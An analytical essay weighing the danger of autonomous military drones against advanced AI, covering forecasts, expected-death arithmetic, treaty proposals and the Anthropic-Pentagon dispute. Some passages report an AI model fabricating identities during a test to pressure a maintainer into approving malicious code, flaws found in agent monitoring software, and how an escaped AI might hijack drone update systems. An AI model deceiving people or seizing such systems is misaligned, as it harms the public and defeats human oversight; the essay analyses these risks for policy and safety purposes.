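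Cheap drones could also help people resist a government. The post mentions an idea from one of Suarez's novels, that citizens might print comparable weapons themselves. Myanmar's resistance groups used commercial drones effectively against the army, but the army then obtained better jammers and had more success getting parts. Their experience suggests that cheap weapons can give rebels an early advantage that a government can later overcome.

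The most important question is probably how many people a ruler would still need. The post's author guessed that building a robot army might take as many employees as Microsoft and Boeing had combined, about 270,000. A commenter replied that a weapon that chooses its own targets still needs people to fuel, arm and launch it. Another cited figures of 168 support staff for a Predator and 180 for the larger Reaper, compared with 100 for an F-16 fighter, although the drones can stay in the air much longer. These crews could refuse to work, as soldiers can refuse to shoot.

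With small drones, a government needs far fewer people to kill an organiser or terrify a crowd. But these drones can't yet search homes, make arrests or guard prisoners, which make up most of the work of repression. Ground robots that could do these jobs would make a ruler much less dependent on the police and army.

A coup might need less, because the plotters would only have to control the capital long enough for other officials to give in. The post suggested that most of the workforce could believe they were making something harmless, while a few people altered the software at the end. If the army already had thousands of networked drones, the plotters might not even have to build the weapons, and the number of conspirators might depend on how many people had to approve a software update.

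## Whether the danger from drones comes sooner than the danger from advanced AI

The argument's last premise is that the danger from advanced AI comes later than the danger from drones, or rests on more assumptions. This premise was easier to defend in 2024, when Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the two dangers. In a large 2023 survey, AI experts had estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In November 2026, one group of forecasters wrote that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

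### Five meanings of "more immediate"

Someone who calls drones the more immediate danger may mean any of five things:

- Drones are already causing harm.
- Serious harm from drones will start earlier.
- The danger from drones rests on fewer assumptions.
- People have less time left to act on drones.
- Drones deserve attention first.

An argument for one of these does not establish the others. Suppose engineers expect a dam to fail in 20 years and need 19 years to replace it, while a nearby roof is already leaking. Anyone can see the damage from the leak without a forecast, but the owner can fix it in an afternoon. The engineers must start work on the dam within a year, so most people would put the dam first, even though it will fail much later.

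A danger that leaves little time to act may still not deserve attention first if it is small or nobody knows how to reduce it.

### Harm so far

Drones have done more harm than advanced AI, but people chose most of the targets. Only deaths in which software chose the target count towards the danger from autonomy, and nobody knows how many there have been. Some of the people who died in Kyiv in early December may have been killed this way.

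Nobody has built a superintelligence, so none has harmed anyone. There have been smaller failures of control over existing AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Anthropic, a leading AI company, disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to a summary linked from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

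Researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, found weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems. METR has also investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These incidents show that developers' control over AI agents is imperfect, but not that anyone is about to lose control permanently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

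### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon depend on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose superintelligence would take eight years at the old pace of progress. It would take about six years if AI made progress 1.3 times as fast, and four if AI doubled the pace. If progress ran at twice the old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, it would take two and a quarter years.

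METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at whether such a speed-up has begun. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

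The main measure combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. These scores cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track broader abilities. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

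Readers cannot check the central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

OpenAI's own figures are similarly mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It aims to have an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision by March 2028.

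The METR findings led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They all expect such AI in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

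They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gives February 2027 if it includes only trajectories that match METR's estimate. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

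The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend the same recent trend and much of the data comes from one company. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new type of model could raise the pace of progress once without making each later improvement come faster.

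The group's forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for general AI from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. In August 2026 the group's most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group now thinks AI has caused.

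That surprise can support either side, since it may show that AI is advancing faster than careful people expected or that one new report can move these forecasts too easily. Mowshowitz (2026) takes the first view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and argues that outsiders should have believed the companies' earlier statements.

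Other forecasts give longer timelines, though most of those in the table predate METR's findings. Rendall and colleagues report that the survey that gave even odds by 2047 covered 2,778 experts. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites forecasters who gave even odds of general AI, by some definitions, within two to five years of March 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

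| Forecast or goal | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey of 2023, cited by Rendall and colleagues | AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasters cited by Aguirre | General AI, by some definitions | 50% by 2027 to 2030 |
| Redwood Research | "Powerful AI" | About 6% by early 2027 |
| OpenAI's goal | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
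| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Sceptics also doubt that highly intelligent AI would change the world quickly, because new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which can take years. This is a good objection to forecasts of sudden economic growth but a weaker one to the fear of losing control of AI, because an AI system could undermine its developers' safeguards without manufacturing anything.

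Whether drones come first depends on which harms people compare. Autonomous drones are already in limited use, so small-scale harm from them has probably begun, but large-scale harm is still a forecast. Choussat thinks killer swarms will be available to everyone in 5, 10 or 15 years, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia have named 2028 to 2030 as the period when they will begin automating their forces on a large scale. If Lifland and colleagues are right, superhuman AI researchers will arrive before either of these developments. Turchin lists a delay in superintelligence as one of the conditions for drones to threaten all of humanity.

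Advanced AI might not cause a disaster when it arrives, because developers might keep control of it or lose control only years later. A state could probably already kill thousands of people in one drone attack. So nobody can say with confidence whether drones or advanced AI will be the first to kill people on a large scale.

### Whether drones need fewer assumptions

Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that the danger from autonomous weapons can be predicted with fewer assumptions about how technology will develop and is "thus a nearer-future issue". Their claim about technology still holds, because machines can replace soldiers without superhuman AI.

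The argument that superintelligence will come later than dangerous drones because it depends on more assumptions is harder to defend now than in 2024. Back then, those extra assumptions seemed to include many years of further research. If AI can do much of that research itself, the many advances needed could come quickly.

The dangers from drones also depend on more than technology. Autonomous weapons would make war more frequent only if machines replaced most of the soldiers who take and hold ground, which has not happened in Ukraine. Leaders would also have to become readier to fight because fewer of their troops would die, and the evidence for this is mixed. Drones could massacre a city's population only if someone wanted the massacre, obtained thousands of suitable drones, brought them within range and overwhelmed the defences.

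The danger from advanced AI depends on a different chain of events. AI has to keep improving until its abilities far exceed people's. Its developers have to fail to make it reliably do what they want, and their tests and safeguards have to miss the failure. The system then has to be able to do enormous harm before anyone can stop it. METR's findings make continued improvement look more likely than it did in 2024. They provide much less evidence about the later steps, although Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue their intended goals.

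Counting assumptions is a poor way to compare the two chains. A danger that depends on five assumptions, each 90% likely to hold if the earlier ones do, has a 59% chance of happening, while one that depends on only two, each 60% likely, has a 36% chance. A writer can also change the count by splitting or merging assumptions.

The case that drones are the more immediate danger is strongest when it concerns a continuation of harm that is already visible, such as drones with faulty targeting software killing civilians in a war, because predicting this requires hardly any assumptions. The prediction that a drone attack will kill most of a city depends on many assumptions, which are not obviously more plausible than those behind a disaster with advanced AI.

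### How much time is left to act

How long people have depends on when the harm will come, how long a response takes and whether they can correct their mistakes afterwards.

It is probably too late to keep armed groups from getting small attack drones, since hundreds of groups have already used them. There is still time to limit the damage, because drones tend to do harm in many separate attacks and defenders can learn from each one. Ukraine did this with Russia's jet-powered drones in the autumn of 2026. An unprepared city hit by a surprise attack would have no chance to learn beforehand, but other cities could learn from the attack.

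People might get no second chance if they lost control of advanced AI, and they could have very little time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but governments have rarely negotiated anything so ambitious in a year. If the longest forecasts are right, governments would have decades to prepare.

Advanced AI is easier to control than drones in one respect, because few organisations can build it. Aguirre, who also helped defend *Slaughterbots* against Scharre's criticisms, points out that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips it requires. He proposes that governments cap the computation AI developers may use and enforce the cap through those companies. Inspectors could visit the largest data centres, but they could never visit every workshop where someone might assemble a quadcopter.

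This advantage may not last. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Running a stolen model at scale would still require powerful computers, but governments would have to deal with more than a few companies.

Competition also makes it harder to use the advantage. Aguirre describes the race to general AI as driven mainly by a few huge companies that hope to capture a large part of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output by automating labour. Some of their leaders say they want to move more slowly. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay arguing that "We Must Pace the Frontier" and described steps his company had taken by itself. Even so, Anthropic's models have been improving faster. A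 company may reasonably fear that if it stops alone, a less careful rival will take the lead.

Governments add to the pressure. The United States restricts exports of the chips used in large data centres, partly to slow China's progress. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire general AI, and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (both cited by Rendall and colleagues). But Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

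The evidence that two governments are racing to general AI is therefore one-sided, much like the evidence of a drone race between the United States and China. The evidence of a race between companies is better, although each company would have a profit motive to build more capable AI even without rivals. The AI race, like the drone race, has already begun.

If advanced AI arrives soon, as some forecasts predict, people have less time to act on it than on drones. Drones are more urgent if it arrives much later, because the number of people who can build and use them grows every year.

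### Which danger deserves attention first

Which danger should take priority depends partly on how many people each could kill and how likely it is to do so. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of deaths. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a drone attack that kills 100,000 people, far more than any drone attack has killed. That gives 50,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. It would cause more expected deaths if its probability were above about 6 in a million (50,000 divided by eight billion).

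Assuming that drones will kill more people does not change this much. If they were certain to kill a million people over the coming decades, the threshold would rise to only about 1 in 8,000. The fact that drones come sooner also makes little difference. If deaths were given 5% less weight for each year of delay, a catastrophe ten years away would count at about 60% of its full size, which would still be tens of thousands of times larger than the drone attack.

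Expected deaths measure the size of a problem, but someone with money or time to spend should also consider how many deaths the extra effort would prevent. If a programme of customer checks, warning systems and city defences cut the chance of the drone attack from 50% to 45%, it would prevent 5,000 expected deaths. Whether the same money would do more good if spent on AI depends on how much it would lower the chance of the AI catastrophe.

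| Reduction in the chance of AI catastrophe | Expected deaths prevented | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | AI |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | AI |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Drones |
| None | 0 | Drones |

AI safety work ranks above the drone programme if it lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.6 in a million. If that probability is 10%, the work has to remove only about one part in 160,000 of the danger. Many people in AI safety would expect any competent project to do better than that.

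But nobody can measure an effect so small, and it might not be positive. Research that makes AI easier to control can also make it more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up the race. If a project raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, it would cause 8,000 expected deaths. The effects of work on drone defence are easier to measure. Engineers can count how many drones an air-defence system stops, and a city can test its sirens and shelters before anyone attacks.

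Extra effort also tends to achieve more where few people are working. Simmons-Edler and colleagues thought in 2024 that autonomous weapons had received little attention compared with superintelligence. That may be true of AI researchers, but armies and their suppliers now spend billions on stopping drones. An AI researcher might therefore add more by helping to draft technical rules for autonomous weapons than by designing another interceptor.

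### Objections to reasoning from small probabilities

Some people reject calculations in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs a smaller but likely one, because anyone could then win an argument by inventing a bigger disaster. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a mugger who has no weapon but threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic. However small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can name a number so large that, by this kind of calculation, his victim should hand over the wallet.

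The probabilities are also guesses, because there are no past cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to estimate them. A forecaster might be able to tell 1% from 20%, but not six in a million from six in ten million, and in the example that difference decides which danger is larger. Someone who compares many speculative dangers will also tend to pick as the largest the one whose probability they have overestimated the most.

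Counting small chances of extinction can even strengthen the case for worrying about drones. Turchin guesses there is a 1% chance that drones alone could cause human extinction, which would mean 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who dismisses this guess as speculative has to apply the same standard to guesses about AI.

These objections work against someone who prioritizes AI catastrophe despite thinking its chance is only a few in a million, but they do not answer people who think it is likely. Mowshowitz writes that if AI takes over its own development as fast as the recent trend implies, it would probably kill everyone. Aguirre notes that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction. These views are not measurements, and people who work on a technology may overrate its power. But a danger that its builders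 take seriously is different from a mugger's story, and acting on a 1% chance of disaster is ordinary, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year.

### The best case for each priority

The best case for putting drones first starts from harm that anyone can observe. Drones are killing people now, targeting software is improving, and cities outside war zones have hardly any defences against a large attack. The case does not require drones to be able to kill more people than superintelligence could. Warning systems, limits on where autonomous weapons may operate and checks on bulk purchases would be useful whether general AI arrives in 2027 or 2047. A government that focuses on AI forecasts instead may neglect people it knows how to protect because of forecasts that turn out to be wrong by 20 years.

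This case is a weaker guide for individuals than for governments, because a single researcher or donor usually has to choose between the two dangers, while a government can work on both at once. The case also depends on practical measures that save lives, since a campaign to stop the spread of small drones altogether would probably fail.

People who put advanced AI first can accept everything in the case that drones are the more immediate danger except its conclusion. They can say that humanity would survive even a terrible drone attack and could respond to it, but might never recover from losing control of a superintelligence. If forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon are right, a small number of companies and governments will make the most important decisions within a year or two. Waiting for the kind of evidence that exists for drones would then mean acting too late. Even a one-in-ten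 chance that the forecasts are right would be a strong reason to prepare now.

People who put advanced AI first have difficulty showing that preparation works. They have no tested method of making a superintelligence safe, and the pause that Lifland and colleagues want would require rivals to stop together. Their priority makes sense for anyone who thinks such a pause is achievable, or that safety research can lower the danger even slightly. But someone who thinks extra effort on AI would make no difference could do more good by working on drones, even if they consider superintelligence by far the greater danger.

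## How military drones and the race to general AI affect each other

Some researchers think that work to reduce the danger from either drones or advanced AI also affects the other danger, because both grow out of rivalry between governments. This makes the two harder to rank, though they can still differ in size and urgency. Even a slight connection could change which work is most useful.

The hypothetical drone programme would prevent 5,000 expected deaths. If it also reduced by one in a million the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills eight billion people, it would prevent another 8,000. If it raised that chance by the same amount, it would add 8,000 expected deaths, more than the drones would prevent.

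### An agreement on autonomous weapons as a precedent

Aguirre argued in 2020 that governing autonomous weapons would be a "dry-run" for governing general AI. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he lists parallels between the two. Both are dangerous at first because they are incompetent and later because they are competent. Rivals feel they have to hurry, secrecy is likely, and people may be unable to predict or control what they have built.

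Aguirre's case depends partly on institutions. The bodies that govern civilian AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they gain no experience with the questions of national power that would dominate a race to general AI. Negotiators working on autonomous weapons would have to face those questions and win over armed forces. Aguirre thought these weapons offered the easiest possible "win" because they had little public support, most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, and no strong interest groups were pushing for them.

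But failure would also set a precedent, because governments that can't agree in the easiest case have less reason to expect success in a harder one. A ban that major powers signed and then ignored might be even worse, because each would learn that the others cheat.

Events since 2020 have made the case look harder. Russia and Ukraine now depend on drones, and companies make money from guidance software, so there are strong interest groups. The talks in Geneva have produced an agreed definition but no ban. But the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues found that the public still dislikes fully autonomous lethal force.

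Even so, a failure to limit drones would be weak evidence that governments could not restrain general AI, because they could enforce limits on general AI through chipmakers and data centres, a method that would not work for drones. For the same reason, an agreement on drones would not create an inspection system that could be reused for general AI. It would mainly give diplomats and officers some practice in bargaining over military AI.

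Rendall and colleagues mention recent assurances from several countries that bear on whether AI could make nuclear launch decisions, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep to a limit on AI's role in them. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. The precedent argument is therefore plausible, but the effect is probably small and could go either way.

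### How a race to general AI could affect drones and nuclear weapons

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race to general AI would advance military AI in two ways. Armies could use general AI directly, for example in intelligence work, or scientists could use it to develop better specialised systems. A government rushing to build general AI would also spend less time negotiating limits or calming a crisis.

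General AI may at first have only a modest effect on small drones. The software that steers them in Ukraine uses small neural networks, and much of the demand for it comes from jamming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who doubt, based on the history of earlier technologies, that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and factories take time to make them. General AI would probably help most with problems that small networks handle badly, such as coordinating a large swarm or telling a lawful target from an unlawful one.

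Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways in which AI could weaken it:

- Drones could cause havoc without obviously crossing the line into nuclear war, until the victim threatened greater force to stop them.
- Fast autonomous weapons could destroy command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves.
- AI could help locate missiles and submarines.

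Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a government that wrongly believed its missiles were exposed might still launch them early. The argument for a link to nuclear instability is therefore fairly strong, though it is untested and drones are only one part of it.

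Drones could also affect the race to general AI. A government that expected its rival to win might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention ballistic strikes, but Ukraine's use of smuggled drones against Russian bombers suggests that drones could do this more cheaply. Fear of such attacks might discourage a government from racing, but an attack might also start a war.

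A drone race might also make rivals trust each other less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that the prize for racing alone may be smaller than it seems, because a rival could steal or sabotage the winner's AI. Suppose the prize is small enough that a country would do better if both held back than if it raced alone. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one country.

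| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, the country should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race. If years of competition over drones raised its estimate from 40% to 60%, it would start racing even though nothing about general AI had changed. This example shows how a drone race could lead a country to race for general AI, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

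### What general-purpose models do for armies

The US military already uses general-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that American security agencies use its models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The military also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The research service found no public evidence as of April that the US defence department was using a general-purpose model inside an autonomous weapon.

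The largest AI models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry, and a drone that relies on a model in a data centre becomes useless once jamming cuts the link. A general-purpose model can more easily contribute to an attack before the drone takes off, by sorting intelligence, suggesting targets or helping to write the drone's software. As with Israel's Habsora, a system that suggests targets, people may act on the model's suggestions without checking them.

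During the war with Iran, the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That statement doesn't include how much time those people had to decide or how often they rejected the tools' suggestions.

General-purpose models may also come to direct drones in flight. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon has run a $100 million prize contest to build voice-controlled swarms. A language model could turn an officer's spoken order into tasks for each drone, while small networks on board handled steering and recognition.

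### How AI companies changed their rules on weapons

Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons in 2018, after a controversy over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company removed the pledge in February 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that Google gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as its reason.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google could not veto any use and had promised to modify safety filters at the government's request. Tom's Hardware reports that Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, but the company could not stop the Pentagon from using Gemini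 for similar work if that work was lawful.

OpenAI had stayed out of classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. At the end of February 2026 it reached a deal with the Department of War, and it published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). One of OpenAI's "red lines" forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract rules out independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

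That condition may rule out very little. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean a person must approve each attack. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that OpenAI appears to be wrong, based on the published wording and American contract law.

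OpenAI's technical safeguard is stronger. The company keeps its models in the cloud, runs its own safety software and involves its own staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A drone that has to survive jamming would, but where communications work, a drone could send its pictures to a distant computer that chooses the target. The Geneva definition would cover the drone and the computer together.

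Anthropic also loosened its rules for national security customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department

In autumn 2025 the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop these two.

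Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position on autonomous weapons on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and proper guardrails don't yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He also acknowledged that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

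The department's main argument was about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or to invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without restrictions, if it did not agree by 27 February. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

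Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", according to Fortune (2026). In a memo of 2 March, he argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the restrictions.

On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract wording, "I think we are very close here."

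The department's concern was reasonable, because an army needs to know that its tools will work in a crisis, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. The company gave evidence that it could not monitor how the department used Claude or change a model once it was in place, and the government did not rebut this. The department could also have chosen another supplier without punishing Anthropic.

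Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic was not an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, as defined by the law in that case.

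On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The case concerned a broader 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but said the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version.

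The Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

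Government pressure on developers to drop safety limits is the best-supported link between military AI and the danger from advanced AI. The US government wanted unrestricted military use and punished Anthropic for keeping a safety limit. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. A developer might face similar pressure if it withheld a model because it feared losing control of it. But the pressure has limits, since OpenAI kept some of its restrictions and still got a contract.

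The dispute also tested Aguirre's hope that AI researchers' opposition to these weapons would have some influence. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But a former Google DeepMind researcher asked many senior people to act, and writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that "Nearly all declined." This is one person's account, but it suggests that researchers find it easier to sign a pledge against killer robots than to confront an employer or a government.

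### Secrecy and restrictions in AI research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned in 2024 that the military value of autonomous weapons would harm civilian AI research. They expected governments with a lead in AI to guard it by restricting exports, checking what researchers publish and dividing up knowledge so that few people see the whole. They also expected civilian and military research to merge, as in China, where major universities had been drawn into AI weapons programmes.

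Civilian and military AI have moved closer together. In July 2025 the US defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the models it uses are closely related to the ones the public uses. Security concerns have also limited who can use civilian AI. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the department had designated as Chinese military companies.

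There is less evidence that drones have led governments to censor ordinary research. The American limits on chip exports targeted large data centres, and Anthropic redacted METR's findings to avoid helping other developers. Both relate more to the race to general AI than to drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the AI race to encourage secrecy even without a drone race, because each side wants to keep its ideas from the other.

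The California judge found that the government's actions against Anthropic had chilled speech. This finding partly supports the warning, although the speech was mainly about how the government should use AI, not about research results. The appeals court found that the government had imposed the designation under review because the company refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

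Military secrecy can also hide failures from the people who could learn from them. Anthropic cannot see the questions the department asks Claude. If the model gave dangerous advice on a classified network, its developers might find out only if the department told them. OpenAI's cleared staff take part in its arrangement, which reduces this problem for OpenAI but not for outside researchers.

### Whether stocks of drones would make a loss of control worse

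An AI system that escaped human control would be more dangerous if it could use force, and a large stock of networked drones might give it the means. It might only have to break into the system that sends the drones their software updates, and would not need to build a factory or persuade soldiers to obey. People plotting a coup might also try to break into that system.

How much military drones add to the danger from an escaped AI depends on what else the AI could do. Suppose it had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without drones and a 20% chance with them. The drones would double the danger. But if a more capable AI had a 95% chance without drones, they could add at most five percentage points. Disarming would therefore protect people mainly against AI of middling ability and would do little against a superintelligence.

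An AI that seized today's small drones would also have trouble using them, because people have to charge them, arm them and carry them to within range. Long-range drones that launched from automated stations, or ground robots that could reload small drones, would be much more useful to it. A drone that accepts no commands after launch is hard to hijack in flight, but someone could still tamper with its software beforehand.

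Armies could also lose control by gradually handing decisions to AI, without any AI seizing a weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that competition could drive this even if each AI system did what its users wanted. An army would take a step in that direction if it let software choose targets because its enemy's software was faster. This gradual loss of control seems more likely than an AI seizing drones, because it doesn't require an AI to act against its users and air defence already faces pressure for speed.

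Some precautions would help against a hostile AI, a human hacker or a coup. An army could keep its drones off shared networks, require several people to approve each update, and store explosives separately until someone fits them by hand. Separate storage would cause few problems for drones held in reserve, but it would make interceptors too slow, because they have to launch within seconds.

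## What a treaty would forbid and require, and whether it could work

An army can keep its drones off shared networks whatever its rivals do. Limiting which targets its software may attack is harder to do alone, because the army might then lose to an enemy without such limits. Supporters of a treaty want all armies to accept the same limits.

Most of them favour a two-tier approach, in which states prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. The ICRC (2026) wants to stop the use of the most unacceptable weapons, but writes that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". It adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

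### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) based its August 2026 working paper on the draft that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was then finishing. The ICRC asked states to keep the draft's prohibitions, its requirements for human control and its rules on testing. It also asked them to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

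The prohibitions in the December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) stay close to existing law. They would bar states from aiming any autonomous weapon at civilians, and from using one that is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering. States also could not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require.

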